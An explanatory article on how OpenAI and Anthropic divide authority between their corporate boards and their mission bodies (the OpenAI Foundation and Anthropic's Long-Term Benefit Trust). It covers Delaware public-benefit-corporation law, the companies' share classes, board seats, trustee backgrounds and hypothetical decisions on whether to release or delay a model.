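# Dual-board governance of AI companies with public-benefit mandates

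## Public-benefit companies and the reasons for dividing authority

Dual-board governance is a loose term for arrangements in which a company divides authority between the people who supply or manage its money and a separate group, the mission body, whose job is to uphold a public purpose. Two leading AI developers, OpenAI and Anthropic, have such arrangements. Each is a public benefit corporation (PBC), a for-profit company whose directors must by law balance profit, the interests of the people the company affects, and a stated public benefit. Each also has a mission body outside the company's board. OpenAI's is a nonprofit foundation, and Anthropic's is a trust.

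Delaware's PBC provisions took effect only on 1 August 2013, according to H2O's *Public Benefit Corporations*, an open legal casebook. Publicly traded PBCs have been companies such as the eyewear seller Warby Parker, the insurer Lemonade and the software developer Veeva Systems, all far smaller than the two AI companies, as ABC News' *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (2026) pointed out. Anthropic's stock-market listing was set to make it the most valuable PBC, according to The Irish Times' *After Anthropic's public debut, will questions be asked about its unique structure?* (2026).

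### Boards, stockholders and duties

A corporation is a legal person separate from its owners, the stockholders. Each share usually carries a claim on the profits and a vote. Stockholders elect a board of directors. The board picks and supervises the chief executive, who hires and manages the staff. The charter, or certificate of incorporation, is the founding document that fixes the company's purpose. Under the Delaware Code, it also sets out the powers and rights of each class of shares. Most large American companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, are incorporated in Delaware, so Delaware law determines what their directors owe and to whom.

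Directors are fiduciaries, which means they must act for someone else's benefit in everything that falls within the relationship, as the law firm MoFo explains. They owe the corporation and its stockholders two duties: loyalty, which means putting the company's interests before their own, and care, which means deciding on adequate information. Courts apply both duties leniently when directors are honest. The board has the power and the duty to make business decisions, according to the state guide *The Delaware Way*, from Delaware Corporate Law, and judges defer to those decisions under the business judgment rule. Directors are not liable for a choice that turns out badly if they genuinely believed it served the company, according to Kennedys' *Reinforcing the shield* (2026).

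James McRitchie, a Meta stockholder, sued on the theory that these duties extend to the shares many investors also hold in other companies. The Delaware Court of Chancery rejected that theory in *McRitchie v. Zuckerberg* (Laster, 2024), holding that directors owe duties to stockholders "as investors in that corporation". According to *Delaware Court Affirms Foundational Principle of Directors' Fiduciary Duties* (2024), by Orrick, the law firm that defended Meta's board, directors must maximize the long-term value of their own company and have no duty to manage it for the good of the economy as a whole.

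Commentators differ on how tightly this binds a director who worries about safety. *AI Governance*, an essay by the investment firm Variant, treats the rule as nearly absolute: directors of an ordinary company may not put a mission ahead of returns. It cites *eBay v. Newmark* (2010), in which a Delaware court struck down a takeover defense that the founders of Craigslist had used to stop eBay, a minority stockholder, from commercializing the site. In *The Promise and Perils of Nontraditional Corporate AI Governance*, the law professors McDonnell and Rozenshtein (2024) accept that profit should prevail in a direct trade-off, but they add that the business judgment rule gives safety-minded managers "significant leeway". Their view is probably the better guide to practice. The Craigslist founders lost because they defended a culture at the stockholders' expense, and a board that justifies its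 caution by the company's long-term value will seldom face the same problem.

### What PBC status adds

To become a PBC, a company names at least one specific public benefit in its charter. Sections 362 and 365 of the Delaware Code's *Public Benefit Corporations* then require the board to balance the financial interests of stockholders, the best interests of those materially affected by the company's conduct, and the benefit in the charter. Anthropic's stated benefit is the responsible development and maintenance of advanced AI for humanity's long-term good. OpenAI's is to ensure that artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can match people across most kinds of work, benefits all of humanity.

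The law assigns no weights to these interests. Directors satisfy their duties to the company and its stockholders if a balancing decision is informed, disinterested and "not such that no person of ordinary, sound judgment would approve". That last test is hard to fail. Owning the company's stock does not, on its own, give a director a disqualifying interest in the decision. Under Section 365, a director's failure to strike the balance also does not count as bad faith or disloyalty if the director has no conflict of interest, unless the charter provides otherwise. Bad faith and disloyalty are the main faults for which a company cannot excuse its directors from paying damages.

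Directors owe members of the public no duty on account of their interest in the public benefit, and only stockholders above a minimum holding can sue to enforce the balance. The company must report on its progress to its stockholders at least every two years, but it has to publish the report only if its charter or bylaws require it.

Even so, the change matters for directors who want to use it. Stavros Gadinis, a law professor at Berkeley, gave ABC News the example of Elon Musk's bid for Twitter. The offer was so far above the company's estimated worth that, in Gadinis's view, refusing it would have breached the directors' fiduciary duties, even if they had thought Musk was the wrong person to police a public forum. Directors of a PBC could have weighed that concern against the price.

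### Why permission was not enough

When Anthropic publicly described its Long-Term Benefit Trust in 2023, it argued against relying on PBC status alone. Directors are accountable to stockholders, who elect them and can remove or sue them, and companies often pay directors in shares. PBC status changes none of this. A director may lawfully put the public first, but stockholders who may want something else still decide whether that director keeps the seat, and the public has no say.

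The company tied this to externalities, the effects of a transaction on people outside it. The general public cannot bargain with a company over its conduct as customers, workers and suppliers can, so the usual arrangement serves the public worse as externalities grow. Anthropic expected AI's externalities to be unprecedentedly large and saw few laws yet in place to contain them. Morley, Berger and Simmerman, writing as the company's outside counsel in *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust*, attribute the same belief to its founders. But Anthropic also held that profit and public benefit do not conflict in most daily decisions, and it expected the trust to stay out of ordinary commercial strategy. The trust was for extreme cases, such as a choice between evaluating a model carefully for catastrophic risks and being first to market.

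A pure nonprofit would have no stockholders to please, but it also could not sell shares, and frontier AI costs far more than donors give. McDonnell and Rozenshtein recount that OpenAI began as a nonprofit, failed to raise enough in donations and created a for-profit arm that could take investment. They regard such hybrids as more promising than PBC status alone. A benefit corporation depends on statements of purpose, fiduciary duties and disclosure, and its managers can use public benefit as a pretext while pursuing profit. A hybrid changes who makes decisions and who chooses the decision-makers. However, it does not restrain competitors, and a cautious company may achieve little if its rivals press ahead.

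### Two kinds of authority

Capital authority is power over money and ownership. It covers raising funds, issuing shares, setting budgets, approving mergers, selling the company or its main assets, and paying dividends. Standards enforcement is the power to check the company's conduct against its mission and safety rules and to act on the findings. It includes reviewing safety tests and incident reports, demanding further safeguards, and delaying or halting the release of a model. Some decisions involve both powers. The launch date of a flagship model determines much of the year's revenue and how long testers have to work, and the choice of a chief executive affects both finances and safety.

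No leading AI company has two equal boards, one for money and one for standards. Meta and Google develop their models inside ordinary corporations, and Musk's xAI took PBC status in 2023 and dropped it within about a year, according to Variant. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) compared the published safety policies of 12 developers and found board-level risk oversight in only three. Only Anthropic had a clear additional oversight body outside its board. At both OpenAI and Anthropic, a single corporate board runs the business and is responsible for both money and safety, while the mission body holds specific powers over that board or its decisions.

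Delaware law gives companies wide room to divide authority. Section 141(a), in the Delaware Code's *Directors and Officers*, puts a corporation's management under its board unless the statute or the charter provides otherwise. If the charter does, the people it designates exercise the board's powers to the extent it specifies. In *McRitchie*, the Delaware Court of Chancery listed the section among the ways a company can depart from the usual model, under the heading "Direct Fiduciary Tailoring". Founders and investors who want directors to have different duties can therefore write those duties into the charter. AI companies have divided authority by board seat, by subject and by veto.

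Division by seat gives another body the right to elect directors. Section 141 allows a charter to grant that right to a particular class of shares, whose holders can then remove, without cause, the directors they elected. The charter can also give some directors more votes than others. Division by seat affects every subject that comes before the board, but only indirectly. The electing body chooses directors and can replace them, but they decide for themselves while in office. A bad decision may be irreversible by the time the electing body replaces the directors who made it.

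Under division by subject, the same directors decide everything, but the charter changes what they may consider depending on the subject. OpenAI's charter allows its directors to consider only the mission on safety and security issues. Delaware's attorney general made this clause a condition of not opposing the company's restructuring, as Delaware News (2025) reported, and the campaign group Not For Private Gain (2026), a critic of the restructuring, called it the most important concession that the state officials won. Because the clause adds no new decision-makers, much depends on whether the directors honestly set profit aside, which outsiders can hardly check.

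A veto lets another body stop an action that the board wants to take. It can apply to either kind of authority. Under the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) with OpenAI, the company needs the nonprofit's written approval to sell its material assets or issue most new shares that carry a vote on directors, and one of the nonprofit's committees has an approval right over safety matters. A charter or a contract can create a veto. Section 122(18) of the Delaware Code permits a corporation to contract with its stockholders notwithstanding section 141(a). A veto is the most direct of the three devices, but it cannot compel action. Its holder can block a release but cannot make the company fund better safety research. A veto also works only if the holder learns of the action in time.

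OpenAI uses all three. The nonprofit, now the OpenAI Foundation, controls the business, OpenAI Group PBC, and appoints its directors. The two have the same mission, and their boards have nearly the same members. The Foundation also owns a stake in the business, so it gains financially when the business does well. *Built to benefit everyone*, by the board's chair (Taylor, 2025), puts the stake's value at about $130 billion at the restructuring of October 2025.

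Anthropic divides authority mainly through board seats. According to its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the filing for its public share sale, the Long-Term Benefit Trust (the Trust), a group of trustees with no financial stake in the company, elects a majority of the directors. Before the offering, that majority was four of seven seats, according to *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026). The filing also provides for a special share that gives the founders' company 50.1% of the votes on most other matters. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) reads the filing as allowing the founders and employees together to overrule the Trust.

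### A release-or-delay decision

A hypothetical case shows how the duties differ in practice. An AI company could legally release a finished model today, which would earn it $300 million more in profit than waiting three months. But its safety team estimates a 2% chance that criminals would use the current model for a major cyberattack, a risk the team could eliminate with three more months of work. An attack would cost the company $5 billion in lawsuits and lost customers, and would cost everyone else $40 billion. The expected losses from releasing today are therefore $100 million for the company and $800 million for outsiders.

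| What the directors may count | Ordinary company | PBC | Mission-only clause |
|---|---|---|---|
| $300 million of extra profit | Yes | Yes | No |
| $100 million expected loss to the company | Yes | Yes | No |
| $800 million expected loss to outsiders | Only as it affects the company's value | Yes | Yes, as it bears on the mission |

In an ordinary company, release is worth $200 million to the stockholders, and the board may go ahead. It may not delay purely to spare outsiders, even if the stockholders also own shares in the businesses an attack would hit, because *McRitchie* rejected a duty to protect such holdings. But the 2% is an estimate. If the directors sincerely believe the true figure is 10%, the company's own expected loss rises to $500 million and delay becomes more profitable than release. A court would be very unlikely to second-guess them, so a cautious board can usually delay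 lawfully as long as its reasons concern the company's value.

The PBC's directors don't need such a route. They can accept the safety team's 2% estimate, acknowledge that delay will cost stockholders $200 million, and delay because outsiders stand to lose four times as much. They can also go ahead with the release, because early access may help customers, profit is a legitimate interest, and the law does not fix how to weigh one interest against another. Two boards could therefore reach opposite decisions on the same facts and both comply with the statute. A board's decision would be open to legal challenge if the directors voted without looking at the test results, or if one of them had a side deal that paid out on launch day.

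Under a mission-only clause, neither the $300 million nor the company's own expected loss would count for its own sake. If the mission is that AI should benefit humanity, the $800 million weighs heavily and the case for delay becomes much stronger. A director might still honestly decide against delay, concluding that people will benefit from having the model sooner or that a less careful rival will otherwise lead development. Directors could also consider revenue as a means to the mission. Anthropic, for example, has argued that commercial success pays for the frontier models on which its safety research depends. The clause would forbid directors to give weight to profit for the stockholders' sake, but this would be hard to enforce because it restricts motives.

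The directors must also decide whether the clause applies. A launch date can look like a safety issue to the testers and a commercial one to the sales staff, and if the board treats it as commercial, the ordinary PBC balancing applies. According to Not For Private Gain, as of September 2026 OpenAI had not publicly explained how it distinguishes safety issues from commercial ones.

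## Who elects and removes the directors

OpenAI's mission body appoints every director of the company. Anthropic's mission body elects four of the company's seven directors, and the founders normally decide the other three. Both companies assign these powers through special classes of stock, which separate the choice of directors from ownership of the business.

### OpenAI's Class N stock

The OpenAI Foundation owns 26% of OpenAI Group, according to Stokel-Walker's *Who Has the Power to Stop an AI Company?* (2026). The other stockholders could outvote an ordinary holder with that stake, but the Foundation also holds Class N stock, whose rights do not depend on the size of its stake. Under paragraph 2 of the memorandum between OpenAI and the California Attorney General, the Foundation's board has the "sole power and authority" to appoint the Group's directors as long as the Foundation holds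 this stock. It can also remove them. Only the Foundation's board can decide to give the stock up.

In the memorandum, the word "sole" applies to appointing directors but not to removing them, so other stockholders could also have a right to remove them. That right would be far weaker than a right to elect directors, because the Foundation would still choose the replacement.

Under the memorandum, OpenAI Group also needs the Foundation's written approval to issue more Class N stock, or to amend the charter or bylaws in a way that singles out the holder of that stock for harm. The Foundation must also approve new shares that vote on directors, but the company may authorize Class B stock, and issue it to pay for acquisitions, without that approval. This exception makes most sense if Class B holders would elect the board once the Foundation had given up its Class N stock, although the memorandum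 does not say so.

The Foundation's choice of directors is limited. Most of the Group's directors must be independent, meaning they are not employees or managers and have no relationship or interest that could compromise their judgment. The Group's board decides who meets that test. The Group must also have a nominating committee made up only of independent directors, but the memorandum does not give this committee the power to refuse the Foundation's choice.

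The main weakness is that the two boards have nearly the same members. If the Foundation's directors wanted to replace the Group's board, most of them would be voting on their own seats. They could still remove one or two colleagues, such as a chief executive who had lost the confidence of the rest. The Class N stock therefore protects the mission mainly against outsiders, since investors cannot elect their own board. It offers much less protection if the directors themselves come to care more about profit than about the mission.

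### Anthropic's seven seats

Anthropic sold 1.127 billion Class A shares at $83 each in a public offering that closed on 20 November 2026, according to Anthropic (2026). Its prospectus sets out five classes of common stock. Three, Classes T, F and E, have no economic rights and exist only to allocate votes.

| Class | Holder | Vote on directors |
|---|---|---|
| T (one share) | The Trust | Elects and removes four of the seven |
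| F (one share) | The founders' company | 50.1% of the vote on the other three |
| A | Founders, earlier investors and the public | 49.9% of the vote on the other three |
| E | Employees other than the founders | None in general elections; votes on certain limited matters |
| N | Mainly business partners | None, except where the law requires it |

The Trust elects four directors, a majority of the board, and the founders hold a majority of the general stockholder votes. *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) warns against adding these majorities together as if they were shares of a single vote. The Trust's stock carries no vote in general stockholder matters, and the founders' share gives them no vote on the Trust's directors. Together, the Trust and the founders' company can elect the whole board.

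The offering also changed who elects the other three directors. Under the earlier charter, as loops described it, common stockholders elected two directors, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and its president, Daniela Amodei. Holders of voting preferred stock, the kind venture investors usually buy, elected the third, Yasmin Razavi of the investment firm Spark Capital. A single general vote now decides all three seats. The investors have lost the one seat they could fill without the founders' agreement, and Razavi would need the founders' support to keep hers.

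### How the founders' share works

The Class F share always carries 50.1% of the total votes, so its number of votes changes with the number of Class A votes. If A is the number of Class A votes and F the number of Class F votes, then F / (A + F) = 0.501, so F = A × 0.501 / 0.499, or about 1.004 times A.

If the Class A shares carry 1,000 votes in total, the Class F share carries about 1,004, so the founders win even if every Class A holder opposes them. If Anthropic then issues another 1,000 Class A shares, the Class F share rises to about 2,008 votes and the founders still win. A share with a fixed 1,004 votes would have fallen to about a third of the total.

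The founders' real margin is wider than this, because they also own Class A stock. Lichtenberg (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* that each of the seven has about 240 million shares. Together they have nearly 1.7 billion, more than Anthropic sold in the offering. Lichtenberg also cites the company's warning that ordinary stockholders will usually be unable to change the result of a vote.

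That holds only while most of the founders agree. A majority of those who remain in the founders' company decides how to use the Class F share, so four are enough while all seven are there. If there is no majority, the founders' company has to split its votes in the same proportions as the Class A vote, so the Class A majority decides the election. Suppose three founders want one candidate for a board seat, three want another, and the seventh abstains. If Class A holders favor the first candidate by 600 to 400, the Class F votes divide into about 602 and 402, and the first candidate wins by 1,202 to 802.

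If the founders split, the other stockholders would therefore decide who holds the three general seats, at least until most of the founders agreed again. Buyers in the offering would still have only a modest say. By Lichtenberg's figures, 846.8 million shares make up about 5% of the company, which implies a total of roughly 17 billion, and the offering covered less than a tenth of that. Founders on both sides would presumably still vote their own Class A shares, and they would compete for the support of earlier investors and employees.

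As founders leave, fewer of them are needed for a majority. With three left, two could decide three of the seven board seats. If fewer than three remain for 90 days, the Class F share lapses and Class A holders elect those directors themselves. The board would then divide into three groups of similar size with three-year terms, according to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, a Reuters report. Companies once commonly used such staggered boards against hostile takeovers, because a buyer with most of the votes cannot replace all the directors at a single annual meeting.

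### The growth of the Trust's seats

Anthropic created the Class T stock in 2023, when it closed its Series C funding round. According to Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust*, the number of directors the Trust could elect was to grow over time and as the company raised more money, reaching a majority within four years. The amendment that created the stock also gave investors in that round and later ones a board seat, which they have now lost.

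Jay Kreps, chief executive of the data company Confluent, was an early appointee. The LessWrong post *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* mentions that the Trust selected him. The Netflix co-founder Reed Hastings and Chris Liddell, a former finance chief of Microsoft and General Motors, also joined the board. Anthropic did not announce who had appointed Liddell, but loops inferred that it must have been the Trust, because other stockholders had filled the remaining seats. The Trust appointed Vas Narasimhan, chief executive of the drug maker Novartis, on 14 April 2026. Palazzolo's organization chart *Anthropic*, last updated on 18 May, listed all four alongside the Amodeis and Razavi.

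For about two years, the Trust's directors could not outvote the rest of the board. They then held a majority for less than seven weeks, until Kreps resigned in May 2026, presumably because of a conflict of interest, according to loops. That left them with half of a six-member board, and the seat was still empty at the end of October. The prospectus is accurate in describing the Trust's directors as a majority of the "authorized" members of the board, because that number includes empty seats.

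While the seat was empty, the founders were arranging more voting power for themselves. In August 2026, The Information's *Anthropic Prepares Supervoting Power for Founders as it Readies for Mega-IPO* reported that the company's leaders would get extra votes for the first time, to help insulate them from outside stockholders. In September, The Information's *Anthropic Seeks Palantir-Style Voting Control for Seven Co-Founders Ahead of IPO* reported that the company was asking its stockholders to approve the plan. The Class F share left the Trust with all its seats but made the other three directors dependent on the founders. Before, an investor-backed director could have sided with the Trust's appointees against management without needing the founders' votes to stay on the board.

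### The check on one Trust director

The Trust has full control over only three of its four seats. Anthropic calls the director in the fourth seat the designated director. According to 凤凰网's *Anthropic上市在即* (2026), a Chinese report of a TechCrunch article, the nominating committee of Anthropic's board can reject the Trust's choice for this seat and put the question to a vote of employees. The committee can do the same if the Trust tries to remove the designated director without cause, meaning without alleging misconduct. The employees presumably vote through their Class E stock.

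The designated director might start voting with management, leading the Trust to seek someone more cautious. If the Trust votes for removal and the nominating committee refuses, the employees decide. If they side with the Trust, the director leaves, but the Trust's choice of successor can also be challenged, so it may have to win a second employee vote to fill the seat. If they side with the committee, the director stays, and the Trust loses its majority because it can remove only three of the seven directors at will.

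A check on one seat can therefore decide who has a majority on the board. It does not let the founders install their own director, because the committee can only refuse a candidate and refer the matter to the employees. If the employees reject the Trust's candidate, the seat presumably stays empty until the Trust proposes someone else. An empty seat can still suit management, because it leaves the Trust with three of six directors and no majority.

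The case for such a check is reasonable. The trustees are a small group with no financial stake in Anthropic and no job there, and they could make a serious mistake or fall under an outsider's influence. Employees know the company well, and many joined because of its stated purpose. But they report to the executives whose conduct may be in dispute, and those who own shares will lose money if a cautious board holds back a profitable product. 凤凰网 compares the procedure with events at OpenAI in 2023, when the staff's loyalty to Sam Altman helped reverse the board's decision to dismiss him. Anthropic appears to have written a similar employee power into its rules.

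Nasdaq normally requires independent directors to oversee nominations at listed companies, but it exempts a "controlled company", in which a single holder or group has more than half of the votes for directors. KSL reports that Anthropic qualifies because of the Trust's power over the board, and that it has used the exemption to put Daniela Amodei on its nominating committee. The Trust's majority has thus let a founder sit on the committee that can challenge the Trust's choice. Her presence need not make the committee hostile to the Trust or decide its vote, but it does make the committee less neutral than one made up only of independent directors, which OpenAI's memorandum requires.

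### A vote of three to three

Suppose Anthropic's safety team wants three more months to test a model, and the decision goes to a board with one empty Trust seat. The three Trust directors want to wait, but the Amodeis and Razavi want to release the model now, so the vote is tied three to three. A fourth Trust director who also wanted to wait would have made the vote four to three for waiting.

Under Delaware's default rule, a board acts by a majority of the directors present at a valid meeting, so a tied motion fails. If a six-member board splits evenly over releasing a model, the outcome therefore depends on whether management needs the board's approval. If it does, a motion to approve the release fails and the model has to wait. Otherwise, the release goes ahead, because a motion to delay it fails too.

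Before the offering, Anthropic's charter instead had the chief executive break ties, according to loops, provided that he was a director and had no conflict of interest in the matter. Dario Amodei would therefore have decided the vote above, however the board had framed the motion. With a Trust seat empty, his casting vote gave the founders' side an effective majority whenever the board split along these lines. A vote on his own dismissal would probably have been an exception, because of the conflict of interest.

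It is unclear whether the casting vote survived the offering. When loops described it in early October, the company was expected to amend its charter again, and creating the Class F share required an amendment. The prospectus cover states who elects the directors but not how they resolve a tie. If Anthropic kept the rule, an empty Trust seat strengthens the chief executive for as long as it stays empty. Without the rule, a vacancy only makes deadlock more likely. The Trust can remedy either problem by filling the seat, though this could be slow if the seat is the designated one and the nominating committee objects.

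### Whether a majority amounts to control

Accounts of the Trust's power differ. Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026), a German version of a Wall Street Journal article, describes the Trust as able to stop company decisions. But Popular AI points out that Anthropic expressly denies in its prospectus that the Trust or its trustees have authority to manage the company day to day or set its strategy. Mowshowitz, reading the same filing, expects the founders to largely run Anthropic until enough of them have left, and the Trust to run it after that.

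The prospectus is consistent with the Trust's majority, because the Trust chooses directors but cannot instruct them. The Trust "can stop company decisions" only indirectly. To block an acquisition, for example, the trustees could offer advice, persuade the directors or replace them, but they could not cast the votes themselves. Under the earlier charter, the company had to warn the Trust before certain major actions, such as transferring a sufficiently capable model, and loops interprets this as a way to give the Trust time to act through its directors.

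Dismissing the chief executive is probably the best test of control, because the board has that power and every other decision follows from it. On a full board, the Trust's four directors could dismiss Dario Amodei over the objections of the other three, but only if all four agreed. If one disagreed, the motion would fail by four votes to three, or in a three-to-three tie if Amodei had to abstain. The Trust could replace a dissenter in one of its three unrestricted seats and try again, but if the dissenter was the designated director, the employees might make the final decision on a replacement. Even after a successful vote, Amodei could remain a director, because the founders choose who holds that seat.

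The Trust therefore has control as Nasdaq uses the term. Founders and investors together cannot outvote four Trust directors who agree. But the Trust's margin is a single seat, the one over which it has the least freedom. Mowshowitz's description fits the company's ordinary operation, since founders manage it, chair its board and decide most stockholder votes. It fits less well in a crisis that unites the Trust's directors, provided all four seats are filled.

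OpenAI's Foundation has more formal power than Anthropic's Trust because it appoints every director, and no founder, investor or employee can formally challenge its choices. According to Fortune (2026), this power is how the nonprofit kept control through the restructuring. The Trust's power is narrower, but its trustees are a separate group from the directors they elect. The Trust would therefore be better placed to notice and object if a company's directors gradually lost interest in the mission. The Foundation would be better placed to act, but only if its own members had not lost interest too.

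The legal documents could also weaken the Trust in ways that its number of seats does not show. In early October, loops noted that the Trust appeared to be party to an unpublished voting agreement, which might bind it to choose directors in certain ways. Before the offering, *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* raised the broader worry that the Trust's founding agreement could leave it too weak to fulfill its purpose of acting against people with enormous financial incentives, even if nobody had intended that. The post also warned, based on OpenAI's experience, that real power in an AI company may not match the documents.

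There is little evidence yet of how the Trust would use its majority against management. The clearest sign so far is that, after Kreps left, the Trust went at least five months without the fourth director on whom its majority depends, while the founders secured theirs. The Trust may have been looking for the right candidate, and the approaching offering may have complicated the search.

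## Who sits on the mission body and what it can see

Nine of the OpenAI Foundation's 11 directors also sit on the board of OpenAI Group, so they already know the business they oversee. Anthropic's trustees do not sit on Anthropic's board, so they are freer to disagree with the company but depend on others for much of what they know about it.

### How each body renews itself

Anthropic's trustees choose new trustees in consultation with the company (Anthropic, 2026). The company's 2023 description of the Trust gave their terms as one year, but trustees can serve several, as Kanika Bahl and Zachary Robinson did from the Trust's start in 2023 until January 2026. Short terms make it easy to replace an inactive trustee, but they also mean that a trustee who falls out with the others may not stay long.

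Anthropic's founders helped select the first trustees, as Stokel-Walker reported in *As Anthropic Goes Public* (2026). Kevin Frazier, who directs the AI Innovation and Law Program at the University of Texas School of Law, told him that this could help preserve the company's mission or cast doubt on the trustees' independence. Frazier called choosing five people for such a role "a gamble of sorts on the character of those individuals". The founders' direct influence has since faded, and by October 2026 the chair, Neil Buddy Shah, was the only original trustee left.

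The Foundation is a nonprofit without stockholders, so its sitting directors presumably choose new directors. The California Attorney General's memorandum with OpenAI limits overlap between the Foundation's board and the Group's, but it lets OpenAI choose the people. Most of the Foundation's directors are also directors of the company it oversees. Neither mission body needs a vote from anyone outside it to choose its members.

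### What financial disinterest rules out

Anthropic's trustees are not allowed to have a financial stake in the company, so they don't profit when its share price rises or lose money when a cautious decision cuts its revenue. The rule evidently doesn't restrict where they work after they leave the trust. Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former justice of California's Supreme Court, became a trustee in January 2026. He left in August to become Anthropic's first chief global affairs officer, as Kahn reported in *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust* (2026). Nothing public suggests that the prospect of a job influenced Cuéllar as a trustee. Still, a trustee who hopes for a job at the company has a reason to stay on good terms with management, and a mandatory gap between the two roles would remove much of that incentive.

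OpenAI Group's test for independent directors is looser, because the Group's own board judges whether an outside tie compromises a director's independence. The Foundation itself also has a large financial interest. It owns 26% of the company and holds a warrant for more shares if the Group's share price has risen more than tenfold after 15 years, according to OpenAI's *Our structure*. Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI’s Restructuring* (2025) warned that the warrant rewards speed where the public might need caution, and that it could bias decisions about releasing models.

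That gain would go to the charity, not its directors, so it should tempt them less than owning shares would. But directors who want the Foundation to fund medical research may come to see a delayed model as a loss to patients as well as to investors. Anthropic's Trust has no such incentive, because its single share carries no economic rights.

### Anthropic's trustees

On 21 October 2026 the Trust had four members and one vacancy, according to Kahn.

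| Trustee | Background | Joined |
|---|---|---|
| Neil Buddy Shah (chair) | Chief executive of the Clinton Health Access Initiative | 2023 |
| Richard Fontaine | Chief executive of the Center for a New American Security, a think tank | 2025 |
| Ben Bernanke | Former chair of the Federal Reserve | July 2026 |
| Christopher Stubbs | Harvard astrophysicist and former dean of science | October 2026 |
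| Vacant | Cuéllar's former seat | Empty since August 2026 |

The Trust had only three members between Cuéllar's departure and Stubbs's arrival. Over the same weeks, one of its board seats was empty and the founders were seeking their extra votes.

The trustees have ample experience of running institutions, but none is an AI safety researcher. Paul Christiano, a safety researcher who founded the nonprofit Alignment Research Center, was among the first trustees named in Anthropic's 2023 description. He left in 2024 for a government post and now sits on the OpenAI Foundation's board. Cuéllar had at least co-led California's working group on frontier models. The directors the Trust has chosen are not safety researchers either. Their careers were in data software, streaming, corporate finance and medicines.

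When it announced Cuéllar's appointment, Anthropic explained the Trust's mix of backgrounds by saying that transformative AI will affect more than technology and business, with large consequences for global health, international security and society as a whole. Shah added that AI was becoming a factor in competition between states and that the Trust needed people who understood this.

This is a good argument for breadth, but a body of five has room for a specialist too. The lack of one matters less than it would on a committee that reviews individual models, because the trustees mainly choose directors and give advice. But they still have to judge whether those directors take the right risks seriously, and for the technical part of that judgment they must rely on Anthropic's staff or outside advisers. Stubbs may help, since he belongs to JASON, an independent group of scientists that advises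 the US government on defense and technology, and has written about the difficulty of reproducing AI-assisted research when models answer the same question differently. For now the criticism is fair, and the trustees could address it by giving the vacant seat to a safety researcher.

### OpenAI's overlapping boards

The *OpenAI Report Card*, a critical review that campaigners published a year after the restructuring, counted 11 directors on the Foundation's board.

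| Foundation director | Background | On the Group's board |
|---|---|---|
| Bret Taylor (chair) | Chief executive of the software company Sierra | Director |
| Sam Altman | Chief executive of OpenAI | Director |
| Adam D'Angelo | Chief executive of Quora | Director |
| Sue Desmond-Hellmann | Former head of the Gates Foundation | Director |
| Paul Nakasone | Retired US Army general | Director |
| Adebayo Ogunlesi | Infrastructure investor | Director |
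| Nicole Seligman | Lawyer and former Sony executive | Director |
| David Vélez (since July 2026) | Chief executive of Nubank | Director |
| Robin Vince (since July 2026) | Chief executive of the bank BNY | Director |
| Zico Kolter | Head of machine learning at Carnegie Mellon University | Non-voting observer |
| Paul Christiano (since September 2026) | AI alignment researcher | Non-voting observer |

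People from business and finance hold most of the seats. The only two AI safety specialists are the directors who have no vote on the Group's board. They have votes on the Safety and Security Committee (SSC), the Foundation committee that oversees the Group's safety practices and can stop a release. Kolter chairs it, and D'Angelo, according to Inside Philanthropy, is also a member. When Kolter joined in 2024, the committee still included Altman, according to OpenAI's announcement, although it was supposed to check his decisions.

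OpenAI defends the overlap as a way to avoid "fragmented governance" and to advance the mission and commercial success together. The overlap also has the advantage that directors who sit on both boards already know what the company is doing, which a separate board would have to find out.

Directors who sit on both boards owe different duties on each, often over the same decision. Not For Private Gain doubted that even conscientious people acting in good faith could consistently keep the two roles separate. Ellen Aprill, a nonprofit law scholar, told Stokel-Walker that for directors in this position "it's hard not to be dazzled by the potential for profits".

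The directors on both boards are also more exposed to investors. According to Not For Private Gain, the Group's charter lets stockholders remove a director by a two-thirds vote, though they cannot remove more than a third of the board in any 12 months. Removing a director against the Foundation's wishes would be hard. If the Foundation voted its 26% against removal, about 90% of the remaining shares would have to vote in favor. Kolter and Christiano are not on the Group's board, so this power does not apply to them.

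EyesOnOpenAI, a coalition of more than 60 California civic groups, wants a more thorough separation. It has campaigned for an independent charity to control the nonprofit's assets, according to the Economic Security Project. Such a charity would not have the conflict, but it would need its own ways to find out what the company was doing.

### Whether Christiano's appointment met the condition

When OpenAI restructured in October 2025, all of the Foundation's eight directors except Kolter also joined the Group's board. The restructuring agreements gave OpenAI a year to add a second Foundation director who was not on the Group's board. In July 2026, OpenAI added Vélez and Vince to both boards, so nine of the Foundation's ten directors then sat on both. On 9 September, about seven weeks before the deadline, the Foundation announced that Christiano would join its board and the Safety and Security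 Committee (SSC), and would only be an observer on the Group's board.

Delaware and California worded the condition differently. According to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025), the Foundation's board had to have at least two directors, including the SSC's chair, who did not serve on the Group's board. Kolter and Christiano satisfy that. The California Attorney General's memorandum requires that "at least one current NFP director" besides the chair serve only on the nonprofit's board. If "current" means someone who was a director when the parties signed, a newcomer does not count, and one of the seven had to leave the Group's board. This stricter reading fits OpenAI's promise that a second director would "transition" to serving only the Foundation.

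Christiano's appointment probably still met the condition. The sentence can equally refer to whoever is a director when the year ends, and the requirement was meant to add a second person without duties to the Group. Even the *OpenAI Report Card*, which dismisses the appointment as the bare minimum and suspects a public relations motive, accepts that it was enough. The stricter reading would have made little difference, since if one of the sitting directors had also left the Group's board, the overlap would now be eight out of 11 instead of nine.

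Christiano is a stronger choice than the minimum required. He led alignment research at OpenAI from 2017 to 2021 and later worked on testing frontier models for the US government. In his *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* (2026), he put the risk of a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control over AI at roughly 4% within a year and 15% within three. He did not think the industry, including OpenAI, was on track to reduce this risk to an acceptable level. He said his decision to join was neither an endorsement nor a criticism of OpenAI's safety practices, and urged outsiders to judge every developer by behavior they could verify.

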